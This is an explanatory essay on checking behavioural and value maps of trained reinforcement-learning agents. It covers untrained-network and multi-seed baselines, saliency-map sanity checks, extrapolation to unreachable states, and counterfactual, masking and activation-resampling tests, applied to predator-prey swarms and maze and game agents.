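No standard optimal policy exists for the arena, because the best escape depends on how the predators hunt. The baseline needs moving predators, because turning uses energy and a prey that knew the predators would never move should go straight unless it was about to hit something. Its map would be almost blank. A more useful simplification has each predator head straight for the prey at a fixed speed and ignores everyone's heading and momentum. If the arena also wraps around, only the predators' positions relative to the prey matter. With 20 possible values for each of the four coordinates, there are 160,000 states, few enough for a desktop computer. If the optimal prey in this simplified game also reverses its movement abruptly at the midline, escaping well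 is enough to explain the edge in the map.

### Other training seeds

Training starts from random weights and involves random events, so a second run can produce a different policy. Dash's gridworld networks had the same settings but differed so widely in success that a map of one would have been a poor guide to the others.

Averaging the maps from several seeds can cancel left and right turns, just as averaging over headings can. It is better to compute the feature of interest, such as the sign of the jump at the edge, for each network and report all the results. If training had no effect on the sign, the chance that five networks would all turn away from the nearest predator would be 1 in 32.

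Mi and colleagues mention 20 random seeds for their tests of prey without certain inputs, but they don't say how many trained networks their maps represent. The number matters for interpreting one of their value maps. In the walled arena, they compared the critic's average value for the prey with its value if each prey were moved to the nearest wall. The value at the wall was lower, which fits a learned fear of walls. But flipping the sign of a network's output weights reverses every such difference, so an untrained critic would also give a lower value at the wall about half the time. The same result in five critics from separate training runs would be much stronger evidence.

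### What happened with saliency maps

Researchers who explain image classifiers faced this problem earlier. A *saliency map* colours each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps produced by several popular methods depend on what the network learned.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. Simple gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. The other test trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95 per cent, although the networks could only guess on new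 images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

The most relevant result for behavioural maps concerns methods that multiply a gradient by the input. After randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the original photograph. A rank correlation that ignored signs stayed high, but one that included signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline of the bird came from the input, while the trained weights determined the signs. Similarly, in the arena, the line comes from the sorted observation, and the weights determine which way the prey turns on each side. A gradient magnitude map discards the signs, which are the part that training is most likely to have set.

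*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) repeated the weight test on reinforcement-learning agents, using four games and 1,000 states from each. It tested five methods that alter parts of the image and measure the effect. Most passed, but the maps from one method, Noise Sensitivity, changed little when the output layer became random. Its score combined the changes in all the actions' outputs, and using only the chosen action's output made it much more sensitive. Summaries of a behavioural map can also miss changes in the network. Entropy, for example, stays the same if a network swaps its probabilities for left and right.

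Another method, LIME, divides the image into patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same score. On one measure, its maps for trained and random networks looked very similar, probably because the patch borders were the same in both. A coarse grid could make action maps look similar for the same reason. Huber and colleagues also scored random saliency maps. Their test reveals the most important pixels first and measures how the agent's output responds. In one version of the test, the random maps averaged higher than every method in two of the games, until the researchers tried other settings. The scores varied so widely that the differences mean little, but without the random maps nobody would have known how easy the methods' scores were to beat.

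Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) defend guided backpropagation in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, arguing that it does more than detect edges when applied to game-playing agents. It helped them find two programming errors in a network that was scoring well. That is some evidence that the method responds to the weights, but they judged the pictures largely by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues showed to be unreliable.

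*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes the more damaging criticism that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object in trained networks, and its maps looked different in random ones. In ordinary photographs, the important object and the strongest edges often coincide, so the test can't distinguish between them. The two-predator arena has the same defect, because the slots swap on the same line where it is best to change direction. A scene with a third predator is a fairer test, because some slots swap without a change in the nearest predator.

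### What carries over to behavioural maps

The same comparison can be made with action maps, but a match means something different. If a saliency method gives the same picture for trained and random weights, the method has failed. An action map can't fail in this way, because it plots the network's own output. If the untrained map has an edge at the midline, the untrained prey would turn differently on the two sides. A match with the trained map shows only that the edge can appear without training.

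The shuffled-label test is harder to transfer. An investigator could train prey that receive the penalty of −1 at random moments, as often as real captures would occur. Training would change their weights, but the penalty would be unrelated to predators. An image classifier can memorise shuffled labels because it sees the same images repeatedly, but a prey's episodes never repeat, so it can't memorise random penalties and its network might learn very little. Such a prey would still be a useful intermediate case between an untrained prey and a fully trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other intermediate cases, such as randomising only one block of the network or using a copy from partway through training.

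Some recent work on language models uses controls of this kind. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in three models and repeated the search on copies with random weights. In one model, the score was 0.80 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones, where 0.5 is chance. A general pattern across the whole network survived randomisation, but the readable features did not, apart from one incoherent group of words. Comparing the results in this way separates what training added from what was already there, which a simple "passed" would not do. However, the study used only one random seed for the control, so it can't show how much random networks differ from one another.

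### The comparisons missing from the Agent Response Map

The Agent Response Map can be compared with a baseline even if no rival tool provides one. Mi and colleagues compared their prey's paths with those of three swarm models. Each model is a rule that an investigator could query at every grid point to draw a map, once the model's response to predators is specified. Mi and colleagues write that "no direct baseline exists" for the Agent Response Map because other methods explain features or summarise paths, which may be true of rival tools.

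Two more maps would take only minutes to make, one from the prey's network before training and one from the rule of fleeing the nearest predator. A third comparison would require training new prey with an encoder that ignores the order of the neighbours. If those prey also learned to change direction steeply at the Voronoi boundary, the task would be enough to produce the steep change. If they escaped equally well with a gradual change, the steepness on the original map would come from sorting the neighbours.

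The value maps of the shape-filling robots, whose peak moved from the centre to the boundary, need a baseline too. A simple count of the free target cells within sensing range would probably show the same movement, since the centre has the most free cells around it at first and the cells still free later are near the boundary. Each robot observes those cells, so even an untrained critic's map would change as the shape filled up. The trained critic may well have learned more than this count, and comparing its map with the count would show how much more.

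### How to report the comparison

It is easy to find a pattern on a map and then a number that confirms it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers used saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents. It found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had any further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues also tested their own impression that, in the game Amidar, enemies near the player were more salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, too weak and inconsistent to support that impression.

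The following procedure guards against this kind of mistake:

1. Write down the claim and choose a statistic before drawing any maps. For the arena, it could be the signed jump J = a(0.1, 0) − a(−0.1, 0), with the prediction that J is positive.
2. Train several networks from different seeds, and save each one before its first update. Also create about 100 networks that never receive any training.
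3. Query all of them, and the hand-written rule, on the same grid, with the same scene, heading and speed.
4. Draw all the maps on one colour scale.
5. Report the statistic for every network, and state how the maps in the figures were chosen.

The colour scale matters because plotting software often scales each map's colours separately to fill the whole palette. The map of an untrained network with outputs between −0.01 and 0.01 then shows as much contrast as that of a trained one with outputs between −1 and 1. Rosynski and colleagues noticed a related effect in their saliency videos, which flickered more when they scaled each frame separately instead of the whole video together. A shared scale makes small outputs look blank, so it helps to also give the jump as a multiple of the map's standard deviation. For the untrained network with weights of 0.8 and −0.3, J is 2.1 and the standard deviation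 is 0.66, a ratio of about 3.2.

The untrained networks then show which values are ordinary. If N of them have jumps J₁ to J_N, the chance of an untrained network matching the trained one is roughly

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : J_i \ge J_{\text{trained}}\,\}}{N + 1}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". With 99 untrained networks, the smallest possible p is 0.01.

Random noise is too weak a baseline, because two untrained prey can have similar maps just from sharing an encoder. Huber and colleagues checked their similarity measures on pairs of random images and found averages close to zero, as they wanted. But a prey with weights of 0.5 and −0.6 shares only its sorted inputs with the one above, and their maps correlate at 0.87. A correlation of 0.87 between a trained map and a hand-written rule is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

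Choosing the statistic in advance also limits the number of chances to find a difference by luck. An investigator who tested each of the arena's 1,681 probes separately at the 5 per cent level would expect about 84 apparent differences between two groups of networks that didn't differ. Neighbouring probes have similar outputs, so many of the 84 could form a patch on the map that looks like a real difference.

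## Counterfactual tests and positions the agent never reaches

The network returns an output for every probe on the grid, including those at positions no agent could occupy. Suppose each animal in the arena is a disc with a radius of 0.05 that can't overlap a wall or another animal. Of the 1,681 probes, 160 have their centres on a wall and two sit exactly on a predator, so almost a tenth of the map shows impossible scenes.

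Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted states by how an agent could get into them. If S is the set of all valid states, then

$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}} \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

S_on contains the states the trained agent encounters when it follows its own policy, and S_reachable contains those it could encounter under any policy. The off-policy states, S_off, are the ones it could reach but normally doesn't.

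The states the agent visited in training also matter for a map. They aren't quite the same as S_on, because an untrained agent enters many states that the trained one avoids.

| Probed state | Example in the arena | Where the output comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Visited in training | The prey swims north along the midline | Training corrected the network in this state or very similar ones |
| Reachable but unvisited | The prey stands still, facing a predator 0.2 units away | The network extends what it learned in other states |
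| Unreachable | The prey's centre is on a wall | The same, and more exploration couldn't have helped |

Reachability depends on the whole state, so a position the prey often visits can still be unreachable with a particular heading, speed or arrangement of predators. Reachability also depends on where episodes start. Li and colleagues placed the predators and prey at random at the start of each training episode, which makes far more scenes reachable than a fixed starting arrangement would.

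Mapping unreachable states can still be useful. The maze-solving mouse never met cheese outside the top-right region in training, so every map with the cheese elsewhere shows states it could not have reached in training. Those maps revealed that the mouse often ignores the cheese. They show what the network does in new conditions, but not that training taught it to do so.

### How extrapolation goes wrong

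Suppose the prey's critic has learned a value of −0.3 for positions 1 unit from a predator and −0.1 for positions 2 units away. A straight line through these points, V = −0.5 + 0.2d, gives +0.1 at 3 units. A curve through the same points, V = −0.3/d^1.58, gives −0.05. Both fit the training data equally well, so the map's value at 3 units depends on which shape the network learned. Here the straight line must be wrong, because the arena has no positive rewards.

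Witty and colleagues measured how badly an agent could fail in such states. They used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a board of 88 line segments, scores the first time it covers each one, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action from the screen image.

Researchers put the agent in reachable states that it didn't normally visit by having it take over games in progress. Human players had started some of these games, and other trained agents had started others. In the rest, the agent itself had played normally and then made 10 or 20 random moves.

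To produce unreachable states, they built an editable copy of the game and changed one thing before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its track, added a segment, filled in one to four segments, or started the player somewhere else.

The agent did worse in the unreachable states than in the reachable ones. In one example, filling a single segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, although the change left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. Filled segments and new starting positions caused the worst failures. The agent mostly stood still and often died without covering a single segment.

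These starts weren't much harder in themselves. Agents trained on boards with filled segments earned 77 per cent of the normal reward, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90 per cent. But even agents trained with enemies removed earned only 14 per cent, so a low score in that condition is weak evidence of a failure to generalise.

Moving the player's starting position is much like placing a probe. The enemies were still at their starting points and no segment was filled, so the player could not have travelled to its new position. An action map of Amidar drawn from a frozen opening scene would have this kind of state at nearly every point.

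The network also overestimated the value of the off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in normal play were small and centred on zero. This is probably because an altered opening looks much like a normal one, so the network outputs a similar value even though the agent then stands still. A value map can therefore show high values in places where the agent would fail.

These results come from one game and from Q-learning methods published in 2015 and 2016, and they don't give a failure rate for other agents. Witty and colleagues found that broader experience helped. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much after human starts and in all the unreachable conditions.

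*Explore-Go* (2024) offers the explanation that an agent trained only along its best routes may learn to respond to a background colour that happens to coincide with one action. Training on more of the reachable states breaks the coincidence, which should also help with backgrounds the agent has never seen. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) describes another way to broaden training, which is to start some episodes from states that other trained agents had reached.

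### Checking a map for extrapolation

One check is to measure how far each probe's observation is from anything the agent has experienced:

$$d(o) = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{o_k - o_k^{(i)}}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

Here o⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th recorded observation, k runs over the observation's entries, and σₖ is the standard deviation of entry k. Dividing by σₖ stops entries with large scales from dominating the distance. To decide what counts as far, the investigator sets some recorded episodes aside and computes the same distance for their observations. If 99 per cent of these distances are below 0.8 and a probe scores 2.5, the output there is probably extrapolation. Algorithms such as the one Li and colleagues used store past observations for training, so the records may already exist.

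Distance between inputs can mislead, because a large change in an irrelevant entry counts as much as one in an important entry. Witty and colleagues instead compared the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and found that the agent did worse in states farther from its training data. But a network may produce nearly the same activity for a new state as for a training state that requires a different action, which would make the new state appear familiar.

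Another check is to train several networks from different seeds and compute the standard deviation of their outputs at each probe. Suppose five prey turn at 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.82 radians per second at one position, and at 0.9, −0.3, 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2 at another. The standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.67. At the second position, either training did little to determine the output or several turns work equally well. The second explanation is likely at the midpoint between the predators, where turning left and right are equally good.

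Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it seems. All five networks share an observation design, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

The simplest check applies only to value maps. In the arena, the prey's return is always between −1 and 0, so any value outside that range is an error.

It is best to leave impossible positions blank on the map and to shade those whose observations are far from any recorded one. Shading only the positions the agent never visited is not enough, because the prey may have crossed (0.5, 0) a thousand times, but always at full speed and heading west. Those crossings provide little information about a slice where it stands still and faces north.

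For reachable states, the investigator can also test the output directly by running the trained agent from each state and comparing its return with the critic's prediction. Taking full states from other agents' runs, as Witty and colleagues did, guarantees that the heading, speed and surroundings can occur together.

### Changing one thing and subtracting

An action map doesn't show why the output differs between two positions. Moving the probe changes its distance from both predators, the walls and every neighbour at once. A *difference map* keeps the position the same and changes one thing in the scene. The investigator draws the map before and after the change, then subtracts:

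$$\Delta_a(s) = \pi_{\text{changed}}(a\mid s) - \pi_{\text{original}}(a\mid s)$$

For a turn rate, we subtract the two numbers directly. Consider the hand-written prey, which flees its nearest predator. If it faces north and we remove the eastern predator, the difference is zero in the western half of the arena, because the western predator was already the nearest. Along the line y = 0, the difference is −1.6 between x = 0 and x = 1, where the prey used to turn left at 0.8 and now turns right at 0.8. East of x = 1 it is zero again, because both predators were on the prey's left and the remaining one still is. If a trained prey's difference map showed a strong pattern in the western half, the prey would be responding to more than its nearest predator.

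The obvious change to the maze is to remove the cheese. Mini and colleagues also made a similar change inside the network. They recorded one layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, keeping the mouse on its starting square, and called the difference the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations wherever the mouse was.

On the starting square, the result is true by definition:

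$$A_{\text{cheese}} - (A_{\text{cheese}} - A_{\text{none}}) = A_{\text{none}}$$

The activations are different elsewhere in the maze, so the subtraction could have failed there. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. The mouse behaved just as it did with the cheese hidden in two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, but not in a third, so "hides the cheese" only approximately describes the subtraction's effect.

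Subtracting the cheese vector might have stopped the mouse from reaching the cheese simply by damaging the network, as any large enough edit could. To check this, the researchers instead added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. This made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, whereas after the cheese vector was subtracted it still navigated well, usually towards the top right. The control therefore rules out general damage as the explanation, though the researchers based the comparison on inspecting maps and give no measurements.

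### Borrowing activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues had picked out 11 of the layer's 128 channels because their activity seemed to follow the cheese. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, then activations from a different maze with cheese in the same place should work just as well. *Activation resampling* tests this:

1. Generate a second maze with different walls and the cheese at the same coordinates.
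2. Run the network on it and record the 11 channels.
3. Run the network on the original maze with the mouse at each open square, replacing those channels with the recorded ones.
4. Draw the new map and subtract the original.
5. Repeat with a second maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

Across 200 mazes, borrowing the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place. The gap is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, though the 11 per cent suggests that they carry some other information too. The 40 per cent is hard to judge by itself because moving the cheese shouldn't always change the action. The new location may be along the same branch, or the mouse may be heading for the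 corner anyway.

They also averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and included 11 randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at a random location |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. The effect looks much smaller than in the first test, and the researchers said it was weaker than they had expected. It looks small partly because averaging over every square hides a large change at the decision square, as the researchers noted. A difference map avoids this problem by showing where the changes are.

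Activations taken from another maze are safer substitutes than zeros or random numbers because the network produced them. The combination is still new to the network, since the values in 11 channels come from one maze and those in the other 117 come from another.

### Swapping the object at the end of a corridor

More recent experiments used Heist, a related game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order, opening locks on the way to a gem. The researchers placed the agent at the base of a T-junction and let it walk to an object at the end of one arm. At every step they made four versions of the scene that differed only in whether the object was the blue, green or red key or the gem, so any difference in the network's activity between the four must come from the object.

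They found the same channels active in all four versions, at different levels, rather than a separate set for each object. As the agent moved, the activity rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers they compared. In the maze network, by contrast, some channels seemed to be devoted to the cheese. Someone looking only for a "red key channel" would have missed how this network distinguishes the objects.

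The swap shows what changes inside the network, but not whether those changes affect what the agent does. To test that, the researchers put all four objects in a maze with four arms and no locks, and added the same constant to every unit in a layer. Without the constant, the agent went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. With a constant of +4.8, it went to the green key first in 94 per cent.

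The researchers acknowledge that such constants push the network into conditions outside its normal range. These conditions are the internal equivalent of unreachable states, so the result shows that the network can be steered this way, not that it normally chooses its targets like this. A gentler edit, setting the activity to zero in chosen regions of the maze, stayed within the normal range. The agent then avoided those regions in every test, whichever object they contained. Most of the results come from a single saved copy of one network.

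### A predator at distance zero

Mi and colleagues used a counterfactual test to study the effect of walls. In the walled arena, it is hard to tell whether a prey near the edge turns because of the wall or because of a predator. They therefore replaced the predator's relative position in each prey's observation with (0, 0). They meant this to place the nearest predator at the prey's position, so that the prey would have no direction to flee in.

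The prey swam in a stable swirl rather than crashing into the walls or moving at random. The critic's values fell towards the walls, and this is the test in which they were higher, on average, at the prey's actual positions than at the nearest points on the wall.

However, the published design also fills empty neighbour slots with zeros, so the network receives a relative position of (0, 0) when no predator is in range. The prey would have met that case often in training. They would never have met a predator at distance zero if the simulation, like the one Li and colleagues described in 2023, uses elastic forces to stop the animals from overlapping. The change may therefore have removed the predator from the observation instead of placing it on top of the prey. This is an inference from the design, and Mi and colleagues don't discuss it.

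The swirl doesn't settle the question, because Mi and colleagues show prey swirling in the walled arena both with and without predators. The altered observation may also have matched neither case. An empty predator slot also has zeros for orientation, and empty slots come after occupied ones. If the researchers changed only the nearest predator's position and left its orientation or a second predator in place, the observation described a scene that can't occur.

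Under either interpretation, the change removes the predator's direction, so the lower values near the walls are still evidence about walls. The swirl may be a response to danger or just what prey do when they are safe.

Mi and colleagues also conclude that swirling is a desired strategy for avoiding walls. Their comparison shows only that the critic assigns higher values to the prey's positions than to positions at the wall. Computing the value with each prey moved to the centre would show whether the centre scores higher still. If it did, the prey would not be swirling where the critic's values are highest.

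A short test could show what (0, 0) means to this network. At the same positions, headings and speeds, the investigator would compute the critic's value for three observations:

- No predators, with every predator slot set to zero.
- The altered observation, exactly as Mi and colleagues used it.
- A predator almost touching the prey, averaged over eight directions.

In the small arena, the critic might return −0.05 without predators and −0.95 with one almost touching. If it returns about −0.05 for the altered observation, the network responds as if the predator were gone. If it returns about −0.95, the researchers' interpretation is right. A value in between would suggest extrapolation. The critic is more useful than the turn rate for this test, because turns away from eight directions would cancel out.

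The investigator could also look up the stored training observations closest to the altered one and see whether they came from scenes with a predator nearby. The distance check alone would be misleading here, because it could classify the input as familiar even if the agent had seen such input only when the slot was empty.

New networks can easily avoid the ambiguity if each slot has an extra entry that is 1 when the slot is occupied and 0 when it is empty. Without this entry, the network has to give very different outputs for a predator at distance zero and one at touching distance, and no state in between ever occurs to train how the output should change between them.

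### Masking an input or retraining without it

Replacing an input to a trained network, called *masking*, shows whether that policy uses the input. Training a new network without the input shows whether an agent needs it to learn the behaviour, and the two tests can have opposite results.

Suppose a prey receives the nearest predator's direction through two inputs, u and v, which were always equal in training, and its policy is

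$$a = 0.4u + 0.4v$$

With u = v = 1, the prey turns at 0.8 radians per second. Setting u to zero halves the turn rate, so the policy uses u. But a prey trained without u could learn a = 0.8v and turn at the same rate as the original.

The opposite can happen too. A beacon above the cheese might help an untrained mouse find it for the first time, and the trained mouse might then ignore the beacon. Masking the beacon would not change the trained mouse's behavior, but a mouse trained without the beacon might never learn to find the cheese.

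Mi and colleagues' retraining tests show which inputs prey need to learn coordination. New prey learned to coordinate without their neighbours' orientations, but not without relative positions. The researchers present these tests as a check that the importance scores from SHAP reflect causes, but those scores describe the original network, and retraining produces a different one. The original prey could have relied on orientations even though new prey managed without them. Masking orientations in the original network would test that.

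Mi and colleagues report testing on 20 random seeds, which could mean 20 separately trained networks or 20 test runs of one network. Only the first would show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky or unlucky training run. They also don't specify whether "relative position" included the predators' positions. If it did, the prey couldn't tell where the predators were, and the loss of coordination is weak evidence of how the prey respond to each other.

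In another test, they altered the finished policy by fixing every prey's acceleration at its maximum while the policy still controlled the turns. The prey still formed compact groups, so this policy doesn't need to vary their acceleration to bring them together.

When masking, zeros are a poor replacement if they also mean "no neighbour". Values from another recorded moment are better, for the same reason that borrowed activations were better in the maze. Shuffling the orientations among a prey's neighbours would remove the information about which neighbour faces which way while keeping every number realistic.

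### Turning a picture into a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues used changes of this kind to test explanations people had drawn from saliency maps. They recommend writing each explanation as a claim about what stands out in the picture, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. They then change the state of the game, not just its pixels, and check whether the claim still holds.

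In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the bricks, and a popular interpretation is that the agent aims the ball at such tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole pattern of bricks sideways, tunnel included. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original saliency pattern. The tunnel's high saliency therefore depended at least partly on its position.

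In Amidar, the displayed score stood out almost as much as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed number to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes reduced reward to some degree, usually because the agent died earlier. So this policy used the displayed score, although the rules don't require a player to look at it. An agent trained without the score might have played just as well.

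The saliency of the score hardly changed in any of the four conditions, so the maps couldn't show which changes would hurt the agent's performance most. This also weakens the Breakout test. If saliency can stay the same while behaviour changes, a change in saliency doesn't prove the agent has stopped aiming at tunnels. Counting how often the ball enters the tunnel would test this more directly.

Action maps avoid this problem, but Atrey and colleagues also warn against *fat-hand* interventions, which change more than the investigator intended. Their example is teleporting the agent to a new position, which every probe on an action map does.

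Suppose the action map for the arena shows a north-facing prey turning left at (0.3, 0). It might turn left because the eastern predator is nearest. But the prey also observes its own position, so it might have learned to turn left whenever it is in the eastern half. Moving the eastern predator while keeping the prey in place can distinguish these explanations. At (1.4, 0), the eastern predator is 1.1 units from the prey and the western one is 1.3 units away, so under the first explanation the prey should still turn left. If the eastern predator is at (1.8, 0) instead, the western one is nearer, and the prey should turn right. If it still turns left, the first explanation is wrong.
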